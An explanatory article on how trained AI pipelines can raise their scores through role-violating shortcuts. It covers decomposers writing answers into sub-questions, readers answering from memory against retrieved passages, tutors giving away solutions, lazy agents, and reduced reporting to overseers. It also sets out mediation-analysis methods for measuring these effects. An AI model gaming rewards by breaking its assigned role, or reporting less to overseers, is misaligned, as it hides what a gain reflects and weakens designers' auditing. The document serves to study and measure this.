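# Separating legitimate from shortcut pathways in measured capability gains of AI pipelines

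## Pipelines, roles and the paths by which a score can rise

An AI pipeline is a system of AI components that pass text or other data to one another to produce one final output. A component may be a model, a tool or a processing stage. For example, a search engine and the model that reads its results form a pipeline, as do a planner and the program that carries out the plan. The designer gives each component a role, which is the job it should do and the work it must leave to others. A message is whatever one component passes to the next. In many current pipelines, the main components are large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The designer usually sets a model's role in its instructions.

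Developers often train a pipeline after assembling it and then report how much its score rose. The score can rise because components perform their roles better, or because a component no longer keeps to its role, for instance by working out the answer and passing it to the component that was supposed to find it. Both can produce the same final score, so anyone who wants to know what the training achieved has to look inside the pipeline and determine how much of the rise came from each.

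### One question, two messages

*Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) studies a pipeline of two language models. The decomposer receives a question and relevant passages, and splits the question into simpler sub-questions. The solver, a model about fourteen times smaller, answers the sub-questions in order, and its last answer is the pipeline's answer. The decomposer's instructions use the example "What is the population of the country where Mount Everest is located?" The decomposer should first ask which country Everest is in and then ask "What is the population of #1?", where #1 stands for the solver's answer to the first sub-question. The instructions forbid the sub-question "What is the population of Nepal?"

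With the permitted message, the solver has to name the country, "Nepal" replaces #1, and the solver then gives the population. With the forbidden message, the decomposer has already supplied the country, so the solver only has to give the population. Both runs can end in the same correct number, so terminal accuracy (how often the pipeline's final answer is right, whichever component produced it) does not distinguish them.

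The forbidden message makes a right answer more likely. Everest stands on the border between Nepal and China, so a solver working alone might answer "China" and give a very different population.

A leak of this kind need not contain the final answer. Cao and colleagues recorded a case in which the question was which other county borders the one containing Imperial, Texas. The decomposer began properly by asking where Imperial is, but its next two sub-questions already named Pecos County, which it had taken from the passages. The final answer, Crockett County, does not appear in the message, so the solver still had to find it.

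### A reward on the final answer

In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts a task, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-reward ones more likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known version, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model write 16 attempts at every question. A fixed rule checked the final answer and the layout of the response, and nothing graded the reasoning in between. Each reward then went through a formula:

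advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. Over the training run, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt at AIME 2024, a set of hard problems from a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This difference of 62.3 percentage points is a measured gain, which is the score after training minus the score before, on the same questions and under the same grader.

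Developers train pipelines in much the same way as that single model. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes several language models trained with a single success-or-failure reward for the whole run. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the sequential case, where each model reads the original prompt and all earlier outputs, and the grader normally scores the last output. If such a pipeline answers the Everest question correctly in two runs, one with the message "#1" and one with "Nepal", both runs earn the same reward and therefore the same advantage, because the formula has no term for the message's wording. That missing term is the starting point for experiments on role drift, meaning a component's departure from its role during training while terminal accuracy holds or rises.

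In Cao and colleagues' decomposer–solver pipeline, training on the final answer alone raised accuracy by 0.310, to 0.550. This is a valid measure of the pipeline's output, but it does not show which path produced the gain.

### The pipeline as a causal graph

We can describe routes to a higher score precisely with a causal graph, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines as a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a direct cause to its effect. A causal path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way.

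In the causal graph for a pipeline with one sender and one receiver, training changes the sender, which produces a message when given a question. The message and the question both affect the receiver's answer, which the grader scores. (In some pipelines the receiver never sees the question, so the graph has no arrow from question to answer.) The causal path of most interest is training → sender → message → answer → score. The message is a mediator on this path, meaning a variable through which a cause affects an outcome.

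If training also updates the receiver, another arrow runs directly from training to the receiver, and the score can rise along a path that contains no messages. This happened in a second pipeline that Cao and colleagues trained, in which a reader was supposed to answer from passages that a search step retrieved. The reader took a shortcut by answering from its own memory, which checking only the messages for leaks would have missed.

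The graph can also distinguish only those paths that its variables separate. If the whole message is one variable, "#1" and "Nepal" travel along the same arrows. Telling them apart requires splitting the message into features, such as how it breaks up the question and whether it names an answer, which turns the single path into two. On a sanctioned path, every component keeps to its role from training to the final score. A role-violating path, or shortcut, is a causal path to the score on which some component does what its role forbids. The part of a cause's effect that travels along a chosen set of paths is called a path-specific effect, and the formulas for it build on the two ideas that follow.

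An intervention sets a variable by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a gas grill, where a knob sets the gas level, the gas and igniter together produce a flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Intervening on the flame means fixing it at "low" whatever the knob's position. If the knob is at "high", the meat now comes out rare instead of well done, but the gas level doesn't change, because an intervention affects only what is downstream. It is easy to intervene on a pipeline in the same way, for example by replacing "What is the population of Nepal?" with "What is the population of #1?" and running the solver. *CausalFlow* (2026) does this with failed runs of language-model agents, replacing one step, re-executing everything after it and recording whether the run then succeeds.

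Agreement between a message and an answer does not establish that the answer depended on the message, and editing the message is a better test than reading it. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write an intermediate structure, such as a grading rubric or a checklist, and then a decision that follows from the structure by a fixed rule. On a fact-checking benchmark, the models' verdicts agreed with their own checklists about 72% of the time. When the researchers edited the checklists, the verdicts matched both the original and the edited checklist in only about 49% of cases. The models were right 82% of the time when they did not write a checklist, which suggests that they relied heavily on the direct path from question to answer. Part of the failure may be that models apply the fixed rule badly, and the problem largely went away when an external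 tool computed the decision. The same model also wrote both the structure and the verdict, and a separate receiver might rely more on the message.

A counterfactual concerns one particular case. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives the basic form as "Y would be y had X been x" in a given situation, meaning all the background conditions. To evaluate it, one infers those conditions from what happened, sets X to x, and recomputes the outcome with the conditions held fixed. In medicine the comparison usually stays hypothetical, because nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment.

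A pipeline, unlike a patient, can be rerun on the same question with the same models. But a language model normally draws each token at random, so a rerun with an edited message mixes the effect of the edit with new randomness. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) hold the randomness fixed. They treat each draw as adding random noise to the model's score for every candidate token and picking the token with the highest total. From the text the model produced, they infer noise that could have produced it, and they reuse that noise after the change. They also point out that two accounts of the sampling can agree about every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals, so the result depends partly on a modelling choice. Switching random sampling off, as Somov and colleagues did, avoids the problem but limits the study to one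 mode of the model. New randomness largely cancels out in a gain averaged over many questions, but it still matters when asking whether one particular answer would have been right without the leak.

### Who decides what is sanctioned

Nothing in the graph marks the path through "Nepal" as improper. Research on fairness in machine learning met the same difficulty earlier. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (Chiappa and Isaac, 2019) discusses a college where women apply more often to certain departments and the choice of department affects admission, so one causal path runs from gender through department to admission. That path may be fair if the college is responsible only for its own decisions, but it may be unfair if women avoid some departments because society discourages them and the college is held to a wider responsibility. The admissions data may not show whether the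 path is fair.

Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, use a definition in which a person chooses the set of impermissible paths to suit the context. The effect can be computed only after that choice. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes making such value judgements explicit as an advantage of causal language.

The designer of a pipeline chooses which paths to a higher score count as legitimate, and the choice depends on what the pipeline is for. Abstract sub-questions let several cheap solvers work in parallel and let an auditor check each step. A decomposer that fills in the answers removes both benefits. A reader that answers from memory does well until someone updates the documents. Which to trust when memory and passage disagree is "a deployment decision, not an epistemic fact", as Cao and colleagues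 put it.

*Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) defines five disclosure contracts for tutoring software. Under the strictest, the tutor may only draw out the student's next step of reasoning. Under the loosest, it may show a full worked answer, but only if an instructor's record, an accessibility plan or the platform's policy authorises it for that particular problem. A student's own request does not count as authorisation. The same line of algebra can therefore break the strictest contract and be appropriate under the loosest.

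The shortcut share, the fraction of a measured gain credited to role-violating paths, can therefore change while the system stays the same. A designer who wants only correct populations from the Everest pipeline could allow the decomposer to write "Nepal". The parameters, messages and scores would not change, but the leak would no longer count as a violation, so its contribution to the shortcut share would fall to zero. The objection that this makes the share arbitrary has force if someone wrote the role down after seeing the results, but much less if the designer fixed it before training and had reasons for it.

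Even a role fixed in advance can leave borderline cases unclear. The decomposer's instructions forbid it to write the answer entity. The question "What is the population of the country whose capital is Kathmandu?" technically complies, but it defeats much of the rule's purpose because it identifies the country without naming it. Someone has to decide whether such questions break the rule before violations can be counted.

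### Contribution, breach and dependence

"Most of the gain came from the decomposer" could be an answer to any of three questions: which component contributed, whether a component broke its role, or how much of the gain depended on the breach.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* assigns credit by each model's marginal contribution to the joint reward. Another way to measure contribution is to remove a component and see how the score changes. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with teams in which a planner reads the requirements, an executor edits the files and a verifier approves the result. Adding the planner raised the average partial score by 2.4 points, while removing the verifier raised it by 5.5, so the verifier's contribution was negative. Neither figure shows whether any component misbehaved, and even a large contribution can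 be proper. In one workflow from *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026), an evaluator learned when to ask for another try and a generator learned to complete the retried attempts. Both were doing their jobs, and there is no obvious way to split the credit between them.

Whether a component broke its role should be judged from its behaviour, because the score may not reveal it. Kim and colleagues compared teams whose roles existed only in the prompt with teams whose roles the operating system enforced through file permissions. Verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times under the prompt-only arrangement and 72 times under enforcement, yet pass rates showed no statistically significant difference. This does not prove that the pass rates were equal. Enforcement also introduced another problem, as cases of the executor doing the planning rose from 261 to 416.

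Dependence is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires knowing what the gain would have been without the breach. Leaking "Nepal" may matter little, since even a small solver can probably place Everest, but leaking "Pecos County" may determine the outcome of the run. Cao and colleagues estimated the total effect by training again with a penalty that held the decomposer to its role, and the gain fell from 0.310 to 0.057.

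The three answers can differ widely, as in this invented example. A pipeline gets 40 of 100 questions right. Its developers train only the decomposer, which has never leaked before, and the pipeline now gets 60 right. The trained decomposer leaks on 50 questions, and the pipeline gets 45 of those right, along with 15 of the others. An evaluator rewrites the 50 leaking messages in the "#1" style, reruns the solver, and finds 30 right instead of 45. The decomposer's contribution is the whole gain of 20 questions, since nothing else changed. It broke its role on half the questions. Measured by rewriting messages at test time, 15 of the 20 depended on the breach, a shortcut share of 75%. If the evaluator had retrained the decomposer under a ban on leaks, the decomposer might have learned to write better abstract sub-questions, and the share could have been lower.

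## How training on final answers rewards role violations

Suppose a decomposer keeps to abstract sub-questions in most of its attempts at a question and names an answer in the rest. Let q be the fraction of attempts that leak, and let S_leak and S_abstract be the pipeline's chances of ending on the right answer after each kind of message. In the simplest case, where one adjustable parameter sets how often the decomposer leaks, training on the final answer pushes that parameter in proportion to

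q × (1 − q) × (S_leak − S_abstract)

Solving and copying earn the same reward, so the solver's work affects this formula only through its success rate. If copying succeeds more often, leaks become more common.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the solver's accuracy. If a question has two steps and the solver gets each step right half the time, abstract sub-questions succeed about 25% of the time, a message that names the intermediate entity succeeds about 50% of the time, and a message that names the final answer succeeds nearly always. If the solver gets 95% of steps right, abstract sub-questions already succeed about 90% of the time, so leaking can improve the results only slightly.

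The same reward also reaches components that got their own part wrong. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* graded each component's output separately and found wrong and unfinished solutions that earned full reward because the run as a whole had succeeded. This does not always lead to role violations. All 36 workflows in that study improved with training (one run each), and components mostly learned what their position in the workflow called for. For example, after training, a model that combined three proposed answers scored close to a simple vote among them. But with the smallest models (0.6 billion parameters), the evaluator often stated the answer in its feedback to the generator. Here again, a sender supplied answers when the receiver was weak.

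### The decomposer starts naming answers

Cao and colleagues deliberately chose a weak solver, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and paired it with a larger decomposer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both are open models, with about half a billion and 7 billion parameters respectively. Real systems often pair a capable planner with cheaper worker models, and the mismatch also makes any drift easier to see. The questions came from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each question requires several facts in sequence, and the test set contained 200 of them. Training sampled four attempts per question and ran for ten epochs (passes through the training data), and the researchers repeated the whole run with three random seeds.

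A role-fidelity probe, which tests a component's behaviour without relying on the final score, tested whether the decomposer still kept to its role. It measured the fraction of the decomposer's sub-questions that contained a gold entity (a correct answer recorded in the dataset). This insertion rate rose from 0.14 to about 0.60, while terminal accuracy rose from 0.240 to 0.550. Most of the increase in the insertion rate came after epoch 4, when the rate tripled within a single epoch. Over the full run, it grew by a factor of two to five in every seed.

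The formula above gives one possible reason for the suddenness. The term q × (1 − q) rises from 0.12 when 14% of attempts leak to 0.25 when half of them do, so the push towards leaking roughly doubles. The parameter updates are consistent with this explanation. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.23 to a peak of 0.55 around epochs 4 and 5.

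Training did more than remove the effect of the ban on naming answers. Before training, Cao and colleagues also ran the decomposer with neutral instructions that asked for sub-questions but did not include the ban. It inserted gold entities at a rate of 0.21, against 0.13 under the full instructions. If training had only removed the ban's effect, the rate should have settled near 0.21, but it rose to almost three times that.

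It is less clear what the probe counts. The paper defines it as the fraction of sub-questions that contain the "gold-answer entity", and illustrates it with the Imperial, Texas message, in which two of the three sub-questions name Pecos County and none names the final answer, Crockett County. Counting only the final answer would give this message a score of 0 out of 3, while counting intermediate entities as well would give it 2 out of 3. The 0.60 probably comes from the broader count, since the paper lists both counties as gold entities and presents the message as a case of insertion.

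If so, the figure mixes leaks that save the solver one step with leaks that leave it nothing to do. It is also a rate per sub-question, so the same 0.60 could come from a decomposer that leaks in every sub-question for 60% of questions, or from one that leaks in some sub-questions for almost every question. The probe can also miss indirect descriptions, such as identifying Nepal by its capital, and it may flag a name that the original question already contained. These limits cast little doubt on the rise, because the same count was used before and after training, but they matter for estimating how much the leaks helped.

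In a second test, Cao and colleagues removed the passages and reran the trained pipeline to find where the decomposer got the names. Accuracy fell to 0.05. A model that remembered the answers would have kept more of its score, so the decomposer was reading them in the passages. This test cannot detect leaking by itself, because a pipeline that works properly also needs the passages. A decomposer trained under a penalty for leaving its role scored 0.08 without them.

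### The reader relies less on the passage

The second pipeline answers yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA, a dataset built on Wikipedia. One model turns the question into a search query, a fixed keyword-matching search engine fetches a passage, and another model, the reader, answers from it. Both models were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Cao and colleagues trained them for three epochs on example answers, then for ten on the final-answer reward, with eight attempts per question and again three seeds. The test set had 176 questions.

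The reader has an incentive to violate its role because the search engine sometimes returns the wrong passage. If the reader answers from a wrong passage, it loses the reward, so answering from memory is often safer. The answer format probably adds to this incentive. The reader's instructions require it to say when the passages do not support an answer, but that reply earns no reward, while a blind guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time. Even a reader with no relevant memory would therefore gain by violating its role and guessing.

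The evidence-swap probe tests whether the passage still determines the reader's answer. One question is whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The original passages place both in California, so the answer is yes. The researchers rewrote one passage to place Mount Diablo in Nevada, ran the reader on the altered text, and counted "no" as correct. Over the test questions, the reader's score fell steadily during training from 0.86 to 0.54 according to the paper's text, or to 0.589 according to its table for epoch 9. Both figures are below the model's score of 0.659 before any training. Terminal accuracy rose over the same period to 0.447.

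Cao and colleagues compare the final score with 0.506, which they give as the chance level for a reader that ignores passages entirely. That level is right for a reader that guesses. A reader that ignored the passages and answered from good memory would do worse than chance, because the swap makes the true answer count as wrong. If the reader follows the passage on a fraction f of questions and otherwise answers from a memory that is right with probability m, its expected score is

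f + (1 − f) × (1 − m)

The fall in score from 0.86 to 0.54 is good evidence that the reader came to rely less on the passage. The size of the change depends on how accurate the reader's memory is, which the probe does not measure. At a score of 0.54, the reader follows the passage on about 8% of questions if its memory is right half the time, but on about 34% if its memory is right 70% of the time.

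For the random-passage probe, the researchers replaced the passage with an unrelated one and kept the original correct answer. A reader that keeps to its role should decline to answer and score close to zero. The reader trained under a penalty scored 0.03, while the unconstrained reader scored 0.19. The researchers take the higher score as confirmation that the unconstrained reader had learned to answer from memory whatever the passage contained. This conclusion seems too strong, because blind guessing would score about 0.5, so a reader at 0.19 must still have declined most of the time. The untrained model had also scored 0.205. The two trained readers do differ, but the results do not show that reinforcement learning made the model more willing to answer without evidence than it was before training.

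### Tutors and memorised answers

A tutor and a student form a similar pipeline, in which the tutor's messages should help the student find the answer without giving it away. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina et al., 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter tutor trained on conversations with a simulated student, a language model whose parameters stayed fixed. After each conversation, the student attempted the same problem again with the tutor's words still in view. In one version of the training, the student's success rate on this attempt was the only measure of tutoring in the reward. On 500 held-out maths problems, a separate judge model classified 89.5% of this tutor's conversations as giving away the solution, compared with 29.3% for the untrained tutor. The student's solve rate rose by 36.2 percentage points over a conversation with the trained tutor,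 compared with 11.3 points with the untrained one. These findings are useful support for the decomposer result because the task, the training code and the method of detecting leaks were all different.

Final-answer scores can rise through recall even without a second component. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been trained with rewards for incorrect answers. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, had still risen, though such a reward is unlikely to have taught it mathematics. They argue that the model had seen the test problems during its original training, and that reinforcement learning made it better at retrieving the stored answers. As training went on, the correct MATH-500 answers became more predictable to the model, while the text as a whole became less predictable. They did not see this pattern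 on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark that they treat as free of leaked problems. The HotpotQA reader's use of memory is a similar effect inside a pipeline, where it also violates the reader's role.

### Lazy agents

A component can also abandon its role by doing too little. ReMA is a system for mathematical reasoning in which a meta-thinking agent plans and monitors the work and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. The two agents take turns, and both are the same language model given different instructions. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that after training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank response or repeated what the other agent had written.

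In one of their examples, the task is to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent noticed the repeated L, missed the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent returned nothing, but the meta-thinking agent then declared the problem finished, and the reasoning agent gave 2,520 as the final answer. The correct number is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. A reasoning agent that counted the letters for itself could have caught the mistake.

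Zhang and colleagues measured this laziness using attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier text. They blocked all attention to one agent's step and compared the model's predictions for the next step with and without the block. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ. A small divergence means the step had little influence on what followed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence, but after training the reasoning agent had far less than the meta-thinking agent.

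Training collapsed the role without raising accuracy on MATH500. The untrained pair of agents scored 75.0 and the trained pair 74.4, a difference of three problems out of 500. Adding instructions against trivial replies brought the trained pair to 75.6 and narrowed the gap in influence. A revised training method, which among other changes rewarded influential steps, reached 78.4. Averaged over seven benchmarks, ordinary ReMA training did raise scores, from 50.2 to 52.0 for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 30.6 to 42.6 for the 3-billion-parameter version, but training a single model without dividing roles did better, reaching 55.1 and 45.7.

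Part of the cause, according to Zhang and colleagues, lies in how the training procedure averages over turns. ReMA divides each turn's contribution to the parameter update by T, the number of turns in the conversation. Take a short and a long conversation that begin identically and earn the same reward, and let κ be the size of the long one's contribution at a given turn, before the division, relative to the short one's. After the division,

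short update ÷ long update = (T_long ÷ T_short) ÷ κ

The short conversation therefore has the larger effect whenever κ is less than T_long ÷ T_short. If the short conversation has two turns, the long one has four, and κ = 1, the short one's effect at that turn is twice as large. In the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied replies had fewer turns, so the successful ones got extra reinforcement.

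Zhang and colleagues add that a shorter conversation also scores better than a longer one when both fail. Their formula implies the opposite, since dividing by a smaller T enlarges a penalty as well as a reward. The theorem therefore explains a preference for brevity only among successful conversations, and the net effect depends on how often the agents succeed. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it. Grading every turn with a separate reward model did not help, and training collapsed after about 30 steps.

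The problem also occurs outside ReMA. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists agents that contribute almost nothing but share the reward equally as one of five recurring failures. The attention test finds such agents, but it would miss a leaking decomposer because the decomposer's messages strongly influence the solver. It is also debatable whether ReMA's meta-thinking agent broke its role. Its original instructions told it to plan and reflect but did not forbid it to calculate. Zhang and colleagues added that prohibition only in the revised instructions.

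### Whether a breach that raises accuracy does harm

A user who only wants right answers may see nothing wrong with the trained decomposer, since the pipeline's accuracy more than doubled. The designer's roles were a guess about how to divide the work, and training may have found a better division.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) supports this view. Its agents trained in groups with a single collective reward and no estimate of what each agent contributed. A lead agent chooses the specialists and assigns their roles. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and the division of labour changed. The share of opening plans that split the building work by component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share organised around building, testing and reviewing rose from 22% to 49%. Few people would call that drift, because the designers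 had left the agents to work out the roles.

Having the reader use its memory can also be a design goal. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trains models to rely on their own knowledge when retrieved text is misleading, and reports an improvement of 22.89% over earlier methods in counterfactual scenarios. A reader that insisted, against the retrieved text, that Mount Diablo is in California would do well by this standard and badly by Cao and colleagues'. Again, the designer has to decide which standard applies.

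Designers usually have reasons for assigning a role, and a reward based only on final answers leaves those reasons out. The HotpotQA reader has its role because documents change. Cao and colleagues treat the evidence swap as a stand-in for a document update, after which the unconstrained reader would be right 59% of the time and the constrained one 87%. This reason has the best support because they measured the effect, though only on artificial edits. In the other pipeline, leaks deprive the designer of the cheap parallel work and the auditability that justified the decomposer's role. For example, an auditor who reads the Pecos County message finds no step that derives the name, since the later sub-questions do not refer back to the solver's answer about Imperial. These losses follow from the pipeline's design, but Cao and colleagues did not measure them.

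Someone who cares only about correct final answers has little reason to keep the pipeline. If the 7-billion-parameter decomposer can find the answers in the passages, it could give them directly, and the solver would add only a chance of copying errors. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* recommends training a single model first and using it as the baseline.

Unrewarded behaviour can also decay in systems that the objection would count as successes. Zarov and colleagues found that their agents kept refusing harmful actions throughout training but reported problems to human overseers less often in two of three test scenarios. The researchers suspect the decline occurred because training did not reward such reports, although their experiments do not isolate the cause.

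### Why a probe is not a share

An insertion rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the gain came from insertion. The rate describes messages, while the shortcut share describes points of accuracy, and the link between them is how much each leak helped. If the decomposer never leaked before training, then

shortcut share = (fraction of questions with a leak × average loss of accuracy when the leak is removed) ÷ measured gain

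Suppose that 60% of questions contain a leak and the gain is 0.310, as in the decomposer pipeline. If removing a leak lowers the chance of a right answer by 0.1 on average, leaks account for 0.06 ÷ 0.310, or 19%, of the gain. If removing it lowers the chance by 0.5, they account for 97%. The insertion probe gives a rough estimate of how many questions contain a leak, but no information about how much removing one lowers the chance of a right answer.

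In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tested a simulated student on a new variant of the problem and hid everything the tutor had written, so that a solution in the tutor's own words could no longer help directly. They trained one 4-billion-parameter tutor only on the student's improvement, and another that was also penalised for handing over the solution or making a false statement. The first gave away the solution in 61% of conversations and the second in 31%, yet the students' normalised gains were similar, at 0.23 and 0.25. This suggests that these role violations contributed little to the gain. It also shows that a violation can persist when it earns no extra reward, because nothing in the training discourages it. The comparison rests on one training run for each tutor.

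A system with a higher leak rate can lose a smaller share of its gain when leaking is penalized. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues added a mild penalty to their tutor's training, the tutor's leak rate fell from 89.5% to 25.1%, slightly below the untrained tutor's rate. The student's improvement fell only from 36.2 to 30.9 points. It was 11.3 points with the untrained tutor, so about four-fifths of what training had added remained. Cao and colleagues' decomposer leaked less often, in about 60% of sub-questions, but lost 86% of its gain when they retrained it under a penalty.

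## Direct and indirect effects of a training run

To turn a leak rate into a share of the gain, an evaluator needs to know how the trained sender's messages affected the score. Mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect among the pathways it takes, provides the definitions. Epidemiologists and social scientists developed it to study people. Because an evaluator can rerun a pipeline, the method requires fewer assumptions here than usual, though it still requires some.

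Let a = 0 before training and a = 1 after it. For a given question, M(a) is the message that version a of the sender writes, and Y(a, m) is 1 if version a of the receiver answers correctly when given message m and 0 if it doesn't. The effects below are averages over the test questions.

The two versions do not have to match. For example, Y(1, M(0)) is the result when the trained receiver gets the message that the untrained sender wrote for the same question. Statisticians call this a nested counterfactual. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with surveys in which people choose between invented candidates for mayor. A researcher would record which party a respondent associates with a white candidate, then find out whether that respondent would vote for a Black candidate of that party.

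### Four combinations of sender and receiver

In this invented example, training updated both the sender and the receiver. The evaluator then ran all four combinations of the old and new versions on the same questions.

| | Old receiver | New receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Old messages | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| New messages | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The total effect of training is the measured gain:

total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25

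The natural direct effect is the gain from replacing the receiver while it still gets the messages that the old sender would have written:

natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15

The natural indirect effect is the gain from replacing the messages while the old receiver stays in place:

natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20

The terms "natural direct effect" and "natural indirect effect" come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001). The effects are "natural" because the mediator takes the value it would have had for each individual, rather than one the researcher picks.

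These two effects add up to 0.35, more than the total of 0.25. To get parts that sum to the total, the evaluator has to replace one component first and then measure how much replacing the other adds. Replacing the receiver first attributes 0.15 to the receiver and 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10 to the messages. Replacing the messages first attributes 0.20 to the messages and 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05 to the receiver. The messages' share of the gain is therefore 40% in the first order and 80% in the second.

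Both orders go back to a 1992 paper by James Robins and Sander Greenland, according to *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021). Robins and Greenland call an effect "pure" if the other route is still in its untreated state and "total" if the other route has already changed. Pearl's later term, "natural indirect effect", refers to the pure indirect effect, which is 0.20 here, but *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) uses it for the total one, which is 0.10. A paper that reports "the natural indirect effect" of this training run could therefore mean either 80% or 40% of the gain, so it should also give the formula.

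The two orders disagree because the effects interact:

interaction = 0.65 − 0.55 − 0.60 + 0.40 = −0.10

Steen and Vansteelandt describe a three-way split that does not depend on the order: a pure direct effect (0.15), a pure indirect effect (0.20) and the interaction (−0.10), which sum to 0.25.

A negative interaction often means overlap. Suppose there are 100 questions, and every question that the old pair got right stays right in all four combinations. Of the questions the old pair got wrong, either change alone fixes 10, another 10 need the new messages, and 5 need the new receiver. The new receiver alone then fixes 15 questions, the new messages alone fix 20, and the two together fix 25. The order of replacement decides which component gets credit for the 10 questions that either could fix.

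The interaction can also be positive. Suppose the sender and receiver develop a private code during training, so that the score improves only when the new receiver gets the new messages. The scores might be 0.40 in three of the combinations and 0.65 when both components are new. The messages' share of the gain is then 0% if they are replaced before the receiver and 100% if they are replaced after it.

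The right order depends on the question. Replacing the messages first measures how much the new sender would help an old receiver, which is useful to someone who wants to reuse the sender elsewhere. If the messages are replaced last, the result is how much the finished system would lose by going back to the old ones. This second figure is closer to what evaluators usually mean by the part of a reported gain that comes from the messages. Publishing all four scores lets readers calculate both figures.

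### Giving both receivers the same fixed message

An evaluator can also ignore what either sender would have written and choose the message. The comparison then gives the controlled direct effect:

controlled direct effect at m = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

In a pipeline, m could be a set of sub-questions that an expert wrote for each test question. The controlled direct effect depends on which messages the evaluator chooses, and it can differ greatly from the natural direct effect. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when receiving a certain treatment, which works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero because it keeps aspirin at the untreated level of none, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at some dose is not zero. Similarly, if the old sender never wrote "#1" placeholders, the natural direct effect leaves out a solver's learned ability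 to use them, but the controlled direct effect can include it when m contains placeholders.

There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding the message fixed blocks the route through the message, and no choice of message blocks the direct route. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect can give a badly wrong estimate of the indirect effect. Suppose that both receivers in the four-way example score 0.80 with the expert's sub-questions. The controlled direct effect is then zero, and subtraction would attribute the entire gain of 0.25 to the messages. Yet the new receiver scored 0.15 more than the old one on the old messages. It had become better at coping with poor sub-questions, which doesn't show when the sub-questions are good.

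Aklin and colleagues warn that such a difference generally mixes the indirect effect with the interaction. They tested this in their survey on mayoral candidates by comparing versions that did and did not state the candidate's party. A candidate's race had a strong indirect effect through party, positive among Democratic respondents and negative among Republicans. Political experience had a large direct effect and only a small indirect one. The change in an attribute's effect when party was added did not reliably show whether that attribute worked through party.

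### Shortcuts can take either route

Direct and indirect effects divide a gain by whether it passed through the message. Sanctioned and role-violating paths divide it by whether every component kept to its role. All four combinations are possible:

| | Components keep to their roles | A component breaks its role |
|---|---|---|
| Through the message | The decomposer writes clearer abstract sub-questions | The decomposer writes "Nepal" into a sub-question |
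| Around the message | The reader gets better at finding answers in the passage | The reader answers from memory |

Cao and colleagues trained two pipelines whose shortcuts belong to different effects. In one, the shortcut is an answer planted in the decomposer's message, so it belongs to the indirect effect. In the other, a retrieval pipeline, the message the reader receives is the passage, which training can change only by changing the search query. A reader that answers from memory bypasses the passage, so its shortcut belongs to the direct effect. Cao and colleagues believe that this reader also had a legitimate way to improve, by extracting answers from the evidence more effectively, which would also belong to the direct effect.

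The messages' share of 40% or 80% in the four-way example is therefore not the share of the gain that came from shortcuts, since all of it could come from better sub-questions or all of it from leaks. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors using a simulated student with fixed parameters, so the whole improvement had to pass through the tutoring conversation. The indirect share was 100% for every tutor, both the one that usually gave away the solution and the one that gave it away much less often.

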